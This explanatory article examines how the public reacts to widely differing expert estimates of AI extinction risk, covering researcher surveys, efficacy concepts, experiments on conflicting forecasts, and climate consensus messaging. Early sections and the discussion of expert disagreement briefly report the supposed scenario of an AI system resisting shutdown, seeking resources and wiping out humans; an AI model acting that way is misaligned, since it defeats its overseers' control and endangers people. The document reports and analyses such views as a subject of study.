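# How the public responds to disputed estimates of AI extinction risk: political action or helplessness

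## The disputed estimates, and what counts as action or helplessness

An extinction-risk estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, usually by a given date. People in the field also call it p(doom). AI researchers, company executives and forecasters have published such estimates for years, ranging from below 1% to above 99%. The public hears all of these estimates, and psychologists and political scientists can study the effect. The warnings might move people to political action, leave them indifferent, or persuade them that nothing they do matters.

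High estimates of extinction risk rest on a fear of losing control of AI. Companies now sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and people hand them more and more decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how a future system might ignore or misread human goals, gather resources, avoid shutdown, and in theory wipe out humans as a means to its end. Optimists reply that developers test and monitor their systems, that a machine would still need people to build things in the physical world, and that most earlier doomsday predictions failed because governments and companies fixed the problems as they came up. If they are right about why those predictions failed, estimating the danger partly means predicting how people will respond to it.

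### What the number means

An estimate of AI extinction risk is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person believes something given their evidence and intuition. An insurer can base a young driver's 4% annual chance of an accident on a count of past drivers and accidents, but nobody can make such a count for superhuman AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but has also told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In September 2026 he told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but still considered 10% within a decade a reasonable figure, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These remarks are compatible because a gut feeling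 can be sincere and worth acting on even though it isn't a measurement.

An estimate also means little without its date, the event it covers and its assumptions about what other people will do. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three estimates from current and former AI company staff: more than 10% within a decade, about 50% with no date, and 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. One person could hold all three views without contradiction, even though they seem to differ sevenfold. If she thinks there is a 15% chance of neither regulation nor a slowdown, that scenario alone adds 0.15 × 0.70, or just over 10%, within three years. The 50% estimate has no date, so it also includes the risk in all later years. The three people presumably do disagree, but these figures alone don't show by how much.

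### How far apart the estimates lie

The individual estimates that Axios collected vary too widely for an average to be useful. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the risk at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Elon Musk has said about 20%. These are famous people with known positions, and surveys give a better idea of what less famous experts think.

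The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It published the latest round in September 2026, but the answers were collected in December 2024, before a good deal of recent progress. The following figures are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian summary. The group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The general question, in the English wording of the 2023 round, asked how likely AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority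 gave large numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more and 26% answered 25% or more.

The AI Impacts survey question covers disempowerment as well as death, so a respondent who expects humans to survive as a powerless species can still give a high estimate. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on.

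In the October 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers. The 1,321 who received the general question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median has since doubled while the mean has barely moved, which suggests that researchers in the middle became more worried but the number of highly alarmed researchers did not grow.

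The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs monthly surveys of experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, or LEAP, 2025). Its expert group is broader than that of AI Impacts. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. In May and June 2026 the Institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It asked for this probability under two scenarios, one in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the medians.

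| Respondents | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment; no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026, slow AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die within five years; by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% | – |
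| LEAP experts, mid-2026, rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 1% / 5% / 10% | – |

The figure of 10% appears twice in the table with different meanings. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, and a machine takeover that killed no one would not count in the Institute's question. Someone who heard both results on the news might conclude that two groups of experts agree.

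The Institute's split into slow and rapid worlds also shows how a dispute about the speed of AI progress turns into a dispute about risk. If we leave out intermediate scenarios to simplify the arithmetic, two experts can both accept the medians for 2100, 10% in a rapid world and 2% in a slow one, and still reach different overall estimates. An expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, while one who gives it an 80% chance gets 8.4%, more than twice as high.

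Wording and audience can shift the answers as much as any argument. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to an audience at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5% before the event began. The paper attributes the difference from the AI Impacts results partly to a self-selected audience, the use of answer bins instead of free numbers, and an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" development. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported as a plain probability what was actually the experts' guess at the share of the panel that would later judge progress to have been rapid. It corrected the report after critics objected,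 according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

Some polls avoid probabilities. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 7.8% found it not plausible at all. "Very plausible" might mean 5% to one researcher and 60% to another. People who ask a chatbot about the risk will probably get a familiar number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that headline figure from 241 models given the AI Impacts question.

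### Why the experts differ

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and said how well they knew certain technical terms.

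The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Safety researchers firmly rejected the off-switch statement, with an average agreement of 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 among academics. The gap was slightly wider on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, at 1.57 against 3.27. The dispute seems to be more about what AI will become than about how to weigh shared evidence.

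Field also found that unworried respondents knew less of the safety literature. Only 21% of all respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that an AI system would pursue subgoals such as staying switched on whatever its final goal. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his data support this only weakly. Familiarity with the term and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated correlate at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and worry could be what leads people to read about safety. Field also ran a small test of whether information changes minds. He randomly assigned respondents to one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their views.

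The sample limits these findings. It included very few safety researchers (their averages are all whole sevenths, which suggests seven people), and most of them came from a fellowship Field belonged to. Experts who were concerned about AI risk may also have been more likely to reply. Field asked respondents whether they agreed with statements but didn't ask for probabilities, so his survey can't explain why one expert says 5% and another 50%. It does show that the camps overlap. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

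### Believing that something can be done

Perceived risk is how likely and how severe a person believes a harm to be. It doesn't include whether the person thinks anyone can prevent the harm. Researchers describe that belief using several notions of efficacy, which are worth keeping separate.

Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out an action. A nurse who is confident that she can call her senator's office and explain why she wants AI laboratories inspected has high self-efficacy. Response efficacy is the belief that the action or policy would reduce the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules. The nurse may feel able to campaign for it but suspect that developers abroad would continue anyway. Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together can bring the response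 about, for instance that enough voters in enough districts could get the bill through Congress. Political efficacy has two parts. The first is the belief that one understands politics well enough to take part, which someone lacks if she gives up on a hearing about model evaluations because the jargon defeats her. The second is the belief that officials respond to people like oneself, rather than, for example, only to AI companies.

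Experts disagree about remedies as well as risk, and this could matter more for response efficacy than the spread of p(doom) estimates does. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Someone who fully accepts the danger would find no agreed advice in these answers. The researchers agreed more about AI safety research, which 72% wanted to see increased, but few members of the public can do it.

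### From awareness to political action

Political action here means conduct intended to change policy, such as writing to a representative, voting on the issue, donating, joining a group or protesting. Several steps can come before it. A person hears of the extinction risk (awareness), comes to worry about it (concern), and agrees in a survey that the government should do something (policy support). She may then say that she would write to her representative (stated intention). These steps don't count as political action themselves. Their order isn't fixed; for example, some people go on a march because a friend is going and begin to worry about the risk there.

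Most polls about AI measure only concern or policy support. In a typical older example, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 risks, but didn't ask them to take any action. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would be more damaging if they occurred. The voters wanted slower development than the experts did.

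A poll on one step is poor evidence about the next, even among experts. Half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment, yet a third of the sample preferred faster development, so concern did not settle their view of policy. Belief in a risk also differs from salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The samples and methods differ, but the two results are compatible, because people can think a danger is real and worry more about something else. Asking about extinction in a poll also temporarily raises its salience.

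Agreeing with a statement takes a second, and promising to act takes no effort and lets people feel a little better about themselves, but acting takes an evening. The number of people who act therefore can't be inferred from the number who agree. In an invented example, if 70% of adults support a pause in AI development, 10% of those supporters say they will contact their representative, and 20% of those who say so do it, then 1.4% of adults make contact. In the United States that would still be more than three million messages, so a low rate of action can matter politically.

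### Helplessness and the states that resemble it

Helplessness is the belief that nothing one does can affect the outcome, together with the resulting withdrawal. Someone who sees only the withdrawal can easily mistake other states for helplessness. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) starts from an October 2025 survey in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and discusses why so few have acted. The survey figure is consistent with several explanations, which call for different remedies.

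Some people respond to the warning with disbelief. Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered* reproduces a readers' question-and-answer session in which one reader could not see how AI would kill anyone and found the whole idea "too wooly to really take seriously". A list of things to do would not help this reader, who first wants to know how it could happen. Indifferent people may accept that the risk exists but give it little weight, because it seems remote or because rent and children come first. Avoidant people believe the warning and are upset by it, so they turn off the news. Helpless people may follow every development closely but see no point in doing anything.

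Another reader in the same session asked whether AI had passed a tipping point after which no action by governments and companies could stop it. This is doubt about response efficacy and may be the beginning of helplessness, but the reader was still engaged enough to ask. Calm inaction should be classed separately. A voter may judge, correctly, that her one letter will hardly change the odds, and leave the writing to others whom she expects to succeed. She is free-riding, and her collective efficacy is high. If she learned that the others had stopped writing, she might well start, whereas the same news would give a helpless person another reason not to write.

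To tell these states apart, a researcher has to ask separately how likely people think the harm is, how much they care, whether they avoid the subject, and what they think they or anyone else could do. It also helps to offer a concrete action and see who takes it. The states still overlap, since a person who feels helpless has a good reason to stop reading about the subject and may eventually find it more comfortable to say that the danger was exaggerated. Avoidance is probably the hardest to measure, because people who avoid the subject are likely to avoid surveys about it too.

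## Experiments in which experts give conflicting probabilities

People can be unsure of a probability because experts give an imprecise estimate or because experts disagree. Two experts might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe somewhere between 1% and 20%, or one might say 1% and the other 20%. The lowest and highest figures are the same in both cases, and some mathematical theories of uncertainty don't distinguish between them because they are based only on the set of probabilities given. People do seem to notice the difference, although its effect on how much danger they see varies between experiments.

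In *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, Smithson (2015) distinguishes imprecision, which a single vague forecast can create, from conflict, which needs at least two sources. Smithson calls imprecision "ambiguity", but economists often use that word more broadly for any situation in which people don't know the probability, including when experts are vague and when they disagree.

When experts are vague as well as in disagreement, it is less obvious how much they conflict. Suppose one expert puts a risk at 5% to 15% and another at 1% to 19%. Both ranges have a midpoint of 10%, so there is no conflict if we measure it by the variance of the midpoints. Smithson also considers a measure that compares the lower ends of the ranges (5 and 1) and the upper ends (15 and 19). Each figure is 2 percentage points from the average of its pair, so the variance is 4, and the experts do conflict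 by this measure. We need experiments to find out which measure is closer to the conflict people perceive.

### Choosing whom to believe

In experiments, Smithson (1999) found that people preferred experts who agreed on an imprecise estimate to experts who gave precise but conflicting ones, and he named this preference conflict aversion. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) describes his explanation as a mental shortcut in which people see advisers who disagree as less credible and less trustworthy. The shortcut makes some sense for measurements. If two surveyors report different areas for the same field, at least one is wrong, but both can be right if they report the same range. It works less well for subjective probabilities, because two careful people with different evidence can arrive at 1% and 20% without either making a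 mistake.

A later experiment, reported in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (Smithson, Priest and colleagues, 2019), shows how strong the preference is. 470 North American adults imagined running an art gallery with room for one of two collections. Each collection had 20 works, some of them possibly forgeries, and a pair of experts had examined it. In one version, a pair who were certain judged 10 works genuine, an unsure pair said between 8 and 12, and in a pair who disagreed, one said 8 and the other said 12.

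Participants then chose which pair to hire in future. They chose experts who were certain over unsure ones 84% of the time, and over disagreeing ones 82% of the time. They preferred unsure experts to disagreeing ones in 65% of choices, which fell to 57% when they saw the verdict on every artwork instead of a summary. Most people evidently want a definite answer, but only a modest majority prefers unsure experts to disagreeing ones. Smithson and colleagues also report that people made more pessimistic forecasts when the information was ambiguous or conflicting, which partly explains their choices. The decisions were hypothetical, and participants earned nothing extra for judging well.

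### Insurers and three hazards

Cabantous and colleagues studied how people decide how dangerous something is, rather than how they choose an expert to hire. In 2008 they ran an online experiment with 80 people who priced risk for American insurance companies, about two thirds of them actuaries. Each imagined working for a company that covers 1,000 homes, where a flood, hurricane or fire would cause $100,000 in claims for every home it severely damaged. For floods, participants also imagined that the federal programme that provides most of the cover in the United States no longer existed.

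Two risk-modelling firms supplied the probability of damage to a home in the coming year, in one of three ways:

- Known risk: both firms confidently estimated 1%.
- Imprecision: both firms said that a precise estimate was difficult but agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%.
- Conflict: one firm confidently estimated 0.5% and the other confidently estimated 2%.

Combining each hazard with each presentation gives nine scenarios. Each insurer saw three of them, with a different hazard and a different presentation each time, and gave the lowest premium they would charge, excluding administrative costs. With a known risk of 1%, the expected loss per home is 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 a year. The table shows the geometric means of the premiums for a one-year contract, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary means are.

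| Hazard | Known risk | Imprecision | Conflict | Conflict compared with imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 | 8.3% lower |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 | 8.5% higher |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 | 13.9% higher |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 | 4.5% higher |

Across the hazards, insurers charged 25% more under imprecision than under a known risk and 30% more under conflict, and both increases were statistically significant. The gap between conflict and imprecision was much smaller, and it was significant only for fire, where conflict lowered the premium. For 20-year contracts, the fire premium was 29.4% lower under conflict than under imprecision, which was also a significant difference. The flood premium was 30.4% higher and the hurricane premium 16.3% higher, but neither difference was significant. With fewer than 30 answers in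 each cell of the design, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference for floods and hurricanes, but it doesn't establish one. People who cite it as proof that experts' disagreement alarms insurers more than their vagueness go beyond the data.

Simple averaging could produce even the 25% increase. An insurer with no dislike of ambiguity who averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25%, expect to lose $1,250 per home, and raise the premium by a quarter. Cabantous and colleagues anticipated this objection, compared premiums with the averaged loss, and still found significantly larger margins under ambiguity. However, the accepted manuscript puts the averaged loss at $1,125, which is $125 too low. With the correct figure, the mean margin is $857 under imprecision and $823 under conflict, compared with $632 under a known risk. Insurers probably still show some aversion to ambiguity, but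 less than the headline result suggests.

Across the three hazards, the median premium was $1,000 under a known risk, $1,500 under imprecision and $1,925 under conflict. The higher of the two conflicting forecasts implies a loss of $2,000, so a typical insurer who heard the firms disagree charged almost as much as if the more pessimistic firm were right. Fire was again the exception, with a median of $1,500 under both imprecision and conflict.

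### What the insurers thought of the forecasters

Cabantous and colleagues also examined how insurers explained the ambiguity. They expected insurers to blame the difficulty of the task when experts gave the same range, and an expert's incompetence when experts disagreed.

This is roughly what happened for house fires. Every insurer who saw matching estimates considered both firms competent, compared with 79% of those who saw a shared range and 60% of those who saw conflicting estimates. The share who thought at least one firm had not done its work very well was 15% for matching estimates, 17% for a shared range and 44% for conflicting estimates. The task was rated highly difficult by 38% of insurers who saw matching estimates, 69% of those who saw a shared range and 68% of those who saw conflicting estimates. The wording may have raised the figure for the shared range, since that scenario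 explicitly mentioned the difficulty.

For hurricanes, by contrast, the insurers rated disagreeing firms about as competent as agreeing ones (69% and 66%). When two firms gave exactly the same probability, 52% found something unusual about it, but only 32% did when the firms gave the same range. Cabantous and colleagues think this is because insurers know that hurricane forecasts depend on which climate model the forecaster picks. For fires, insurers have long records of claims and expect competent people to agree.

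Disagreement hurt the forecasters' reputation most for fire, the only hazard for which insurers set lower premiums when the forecasters disagreed than when they gave the same range. So losing faith in an expert doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. The insurers may have ignored the forecasters and relied on what they already knew about fires.

### Other people, other hazards

Students facing hypothetical losses of money reacted to conflict in nearly the opposite way from the typical insurer, treating a disputed risk as less serious than an agreed or vague one. In Paris, 61 engineering students chose repeatedly between a gamble that could lose them €1,000 and a certain loss, until the experimenters could tell which certain loss each student found as bad as the gamble. That loss averaged €146 when two experts both put the chance of losing at 10%, €221 when both gave a range from 0%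 to 20%, and €102 when one confidently said 0% and the other confidently said 20%.

The likely reason is that people give more credit to an expert who sounds sure, and an expert who says 0% claims to know that the loss won't happen, while one who says 20% admits to being unsure. Certainty can also pull beliefs upward. In a follow-up, students in Rotterdam who were given expert estimates of 80% and 100% put the probability at 91% on average, slightly above the midpoint. The effect on stated beliefs was small, and the Rotterdam students treated the risk as about 10% when the estimates were 0% and 20%, so the sharp drop in Paris may not be typical. The effect is still relevant to AI, because Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% is close to certainty and some sceptics dismiss extinction just as firmly.

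Experiments with sea-level forecasts come closer to a public dispute about the future. In the first, 130 students at two New York universities read projections of sea-level rise on the southern California coast over 50 years. One pair of scientists disagreed, one projecting 10 inches and the other 40. A second pair agreed on a range of 10 to 40 inches. In a third pair, one scientist projected 10 to 25 inches and the other 25 to 40. The students' best guesses were close to 25 inches in every case. They were most confident in those guesses when the scientists agreed on a range (4.28 on a seven-point scale) and least confident when the scientists gave the conflicting estimates of 10 and 40 inches (3.78). They also rated the shared range as more credible and more complete.

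A second experiment, with 937 usable responses mostly from a national online panel, tested which of 30 pairs of ranges people see as disagreement. Their ratings depended mainly on overlap. People rated a pair much like full agreement when one range lay inside the other or partly overlapped it, and like outright conflict when the ranges only touched or had a gap between them. They would therefore probably see the imaginary experts with ranges of 5% to 15% and 1% to 19% as agreeing, as the midpoint measure of conflict implies.

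The best guesses in this larger sample also fell below the midpoint of the forecasts, by 2.2 inches when the scientists shared a range and by 3.7 inches when they conflicted. So disagreement made these people expect a somewhat smaller rise in sea level. They may have suspected that the scientist with the higher figure was being alarmist, or found it hard to imagine so much change.

In two studies using a variety of scenarios, Visschers (2017, *Judgments under uncertainty*) found that respondents mainly avoided conflicting forecasts. They avoided imprecise ones only when she described the imprecision in both words and numbers. When she asked them to judge the information instead of choosing between options, they did not distinguish imprecision from conflict. She suggests that an imprecise forecast differs from a precise, agreed one only in certainty, while a conflicting forecast also differs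 in credibility, which makes the contrast easier to see. She advises communicators to explain why the experts disagree and how credible each of them is.

Together, the experiments suggest that people prefer experts who agree, even on something vague. They don't show that conflict consistently raises or lowers people's estimates of risk, and someone who dislikes a dispute can still come away from it less worried. Conflict moved the median insurer towards the worse forecast for floods and hurricanes, but it moved the Paris students and the online panel towards the milder one.

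### A dispute between 1% and 20%

Suppose a woman hears one expert put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another put it at 20%. If she weights them equally, her estimate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. If she gives the higher estimate a weight of 0.7, because she thinks it safer to overestimate the risk, she gets 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.3%. If she decides the second expert is not credible and ignores him, her estimate is 1%.

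She could also take the geometric mean, about 4.5%, which is as many times larger than 1% as it is smaller than 20%. People can hear the same two statements and form beliefs more than ten times apart without making an arithmetic mistake.

Whether the dispute raises or lowers her concern also depends on what she believed before. If she had never thought about the risk and assumed it was near zero, each of these answers except perhaps the 1% makes her more worried. If she had read only the second expert and believed 20%, they all make her less worried. A poll taken after a public dispute could therefore show no change on average even if many people had become much more or much less worried.

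### Overreacting, or falling back on one's own opinion

The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Wesley Magat described one way concern could rise, which they called alarmist learning. The weights in an average add up to one, but an alarmist learner, in the strict sense, gives outside sources weights that exceed one, either singly or together. She may therefore hear estimates of 1% and 20% and end up at 25%. Viscusi used the idea more loosely in his 1997 paper on "alarmist decisions", for people who hear divergent estimates of a risk and lean too far towards the worst of them. The woman who reaches 14.3% could be alarmist only in the looser sense.

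In *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, Cameron (2002) surveyed 608 college students. They first drew arrows on pictures of thermometers to show the average local temperature they expected in 2011–2020, and how high or low it might go. They then saw forecasts that the survey attributed to government scientists and to environmental groups, and drew their arrows again. Cameron varied the forecasts at random so that she could estimate how much weight the students gave to each source and to their own earlier opinion.

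She found no alarmist learning on average. People may still have leaned towards the worse forecast, though, because she estimated the weight they gave to each of the two named sources, not to whichever forecast was higher.

Her clearest result is that students gave more weight to their earlier beliefs when the two outside forecasts were further apart. In her model, a person's own opinion has a relative weight of 1 + *κD*, where *D* is the distance between the outside forecasts and *κ* measures the person's aversion to disagreement. Each outside source has a fixed relative weight. If *κ* is zero, disagreement doesn't affect the weights.

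We can apply the model to the dispute about AI, with invented numbers. One listener starts at 2% and another at 30%. If the experts' disagreement has no effect, each listener gives a third of the weight to her own opinion and a third to each expert. They end up at 7.7% and 17%, and the gap between them shrinks from 28 percentage points to 9.3. If *κD* is 2, each listener gives three fifths of the weight to her own opinion and one fifth to each expert. They then end up at 5.4% and 22.2%, and the gap shrinks only to 16.8 points. A dispute can therefore preserve differences that people already had, which also makes manufactured doubt useful to anyone who benefits from inaction.

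### Explaining why experts disagree

How much weight people give an expert depends partly on how they explain the disagreement. People who know little about a subject, or who are less comfortable with numbers, tend to attribute it to incompetence. Those who know more are more likely to suspect bias and conflicts of interest, and those who are good with numbers more often accept that the world is complicated and partly random. For AI risk, only this last explanation gives people a reason to consider both forecasts. People who suspect incompetence look for the better expert, while those who suspect bias ask what each expert stands to gain. An AI executive who warns about his own product can look either unusually candid or eager to advertise its power.

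People's values also affect whom they regard as an expert. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, and his colleagues showed this in 2011 by describing fictional scientists with impressive credentials and varying their conclusions on climate change, nuclear waste and gun laws. People were more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when his conclusion fit their own cultural outlook. Two groups can therefore both sincerely defer to experts and still disagree, because they count different people as experts.

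Cameron's students partly fit this pattern. The more conservative they were, the less weight they gave to either source's figure for how high temperatures might go. Their politics did not consistently affect how they used the government scientists' central forecast. Students who thought that the researchers favoured climate programmes also gave less weight to the government scientists' high figure. Values seem to have had the most influence on how students used the worst-case figures, which are also the most important part of a forecast in a debate about extinction.

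By contrast, the sea-level experiments found no differences by political identity or by belief in climate change. The scientists they described had names like "Scientist A", which gave participants no clue about whose side they were on. In public debates about AI, the experts have names, employers and well-known opinions, so we should expect people's values to matter more than in these experiments.

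### From floods to extinction

AI extinction has no track record, which makes it more like the hurricane risk the insurers assessed than the fire risk. People who understand how experts estimate p(doom) might therefore be no more surprised by disagreement than the insurers were by rival hurricane models. But most people don't know how experts make these estimates. If they assume that science normally gives one right answer, they may doubt the forecasters' competence, as the insurers did when fire estimates conflicted. Unlike the insurers, they have no claims records to fall back on.

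People can't judge AI extinction forecasters by their track records. Hurricane modellers make forecasts every year, so an insurer can eventually drop the ones who do badly, and a chemical test can sometimes settle a dispute between art experts. But nobody would be left to see an extinction forecast proved right, and each year of survival is only weak evidence against an expert who said 10% or even 20% for a whole century. People therefore have to rely on confidence, reputation, apparent motives and shared values. This probably makes the laboratory findings about confidence and values more relevant to AI than the size of any insurance premium.

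Estimates of AI risk also differ by more than the forecasts in these experiments. The insurers' forecasts differed by a factor of four, as did the sea-level forecasts. The two experts in the example differ by a factor of 20, and some published estimates of p(doom) are even further apart. Averaging 0.5% and 2% feels natural, but the average of 1% and 99% is 50%, which neither expert believes, and people may be more tempted to pick a side or ignore both. The experiments also used two experts at a time, whereas a reader who follows AI may see a dozen individual estimates and surveys of thousands of researchers.

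Moreover, an insurer can respond to ambiguity simply by charging customers more, but a citizen who raises her estimate from 5% to 14% has no equivalent option. None of these experiments measured whether people would write to a representative or feel that nothing they do matters. Conflicting estimates could weaken response efficacy if they persuade people that nobody understands the problem well enough to fix it, but this is conjecture.

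### Does disagreement justify precaution?

Disagreement among experts is arguably a reason to act sooner, though politicians often treat it as a reason to wait. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, studied 80 policymakers from the 2015 United Nations climate negotiations in Paris. In a simple experiment with urns of red and black balls, the policymakers generally preferred urns whose contents they knew. Trouble with calculating probabilities did not seem to fully explain this preference. Berger and Bosetti cite earlier work in climate economics showing that a government with such preferences should adopt stricter environmental policies when the science is ambiguous.

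Suppose, in the example with forecasts of 1% and 20%, that a policy would halve the risk of catastrophe and cost 6% of the harm the catastrophe would do. At the average forecast of 10.5%, the policy removes 5.25 percentage points of risk, so its expected benefit is 5.25% of the harm, which is less than its cost. A government that dislikes ambiguity and gives the worse forecast a weight of 0.7 starts from 14.3%, so the policy removes 7.15 points and is worth adopting, even though the facts and the experts' forecasts are the same.

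Philosophers and economists dispute whether aversion to ambiguity is rational. Berger and Bosetti report critics' objection that it can lead people to avoid useful information. Defenders reply that the standard theory requires a precise probability for every event, and that it is reasonable to admit not having one. A weaker case for precaution doesn't depend on this dispute. Someone who gives the two forecasts equal weight arrives at 10.5%, more than ten times the lower figure, so disagreement alone gives her no reason to act as if the optimist were right.

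The argument for precaution is weaker when experts disagree about the remedy as much as about the danger. They might disagree, for example, about whether a pause in AI development would halve the risk, leave it unchanged or give the lead to a more reckless developer. Someone who dislikes ambiguity would then have a reason to be wary of the pause too, and might prefer measures whose benefits depend less on which experts are right, such as AI safety research.

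## Climate change: telling the public how far scientists agree

Laboratory experiments showed that people who hear experts disagree tend to find them less credible. Climate scientists, by contrast, largely agree. At least 97% have concluded that humans are changing the climate, but in 2014 only 12% of Americans put the level of agreement at 90% or higher, according to van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. A consensus message corrects this mistake by telling people what share of experts agree on a claim. If people withhold support for action because they think the science is disputed, the correction should make them more supportive.

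### The gateway belief model

Van der Linden and colleagues turned this idea into the gateway belief model. In the model, a consensus message raises perceived agreement, the share of scientists people think agree. This higher estimate strengthens people's belief that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and makes them more worried. Those beliefs and that worry then increase their support for public action. Perceived agreement is the "gateway" because the message is supposed to affect everything else through it.

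The first step is a small one, because a conservative who dislikes climate policy can accept that nearly all climate scientists believe in human-caused climate change without giving up any of her own opinions. She may then take their agreement as a sign that they are right, as people often do with experts.

The original experiment surveyed the same 1,104 Americans twice online. Between the two surveys, the treatment groups saw the 97% figure in formats such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor. On scales from 0 to 100, the average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 67% to 80%, worry rose from 62.8 to 67.3, and support for action rose from 75.2 to 76.9.

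The message raised perceived agreement by 12.8 points, but the published coefficients predict a rise in support of only about half a point out of 100. Each point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points of belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points of belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 points of worry. The two beliefs also added slightly to worry. This implies that the first belief rose by about 1.5 points, the second by 1.9, and worry by 1.3. A point of either belief went with 0.08 points of support, and a point of worry with 0.19, so the predicted rise in support is 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.08 × 1.9 + 0.19 × 1.3, or about 0.5 points.

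### Does the last step hold?

In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), the legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed the data and found that people who had seen a message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The reply, *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, maintains that the message changed key beliefs directly, but affected support only indirectly.

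The dispute is partly about what randomisation can prove. The experimenters decided at random who saw a message, so any difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance. But they didn't randomly assign worry. If a participant's worry and support both rise, the worry may have caused the support, or she may have given more emphatic answers the second time. In the second case, the model could show an effect of worry on support that doesn't exist.

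A larger experiment by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, made the direct comparison more reliable. They showed half of 6,301 Americans the 97% message and gave the other half a word-sorting task, hiding the survey's purpose among questions about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and Star Wars. This time, support for action rose more in the message group, by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.03 in the control group. Simple before-and-after figures can still mislead, because worry rose by 0.18 points even in the control group, nearly two thirds of the 0.28-point rise in the message group.

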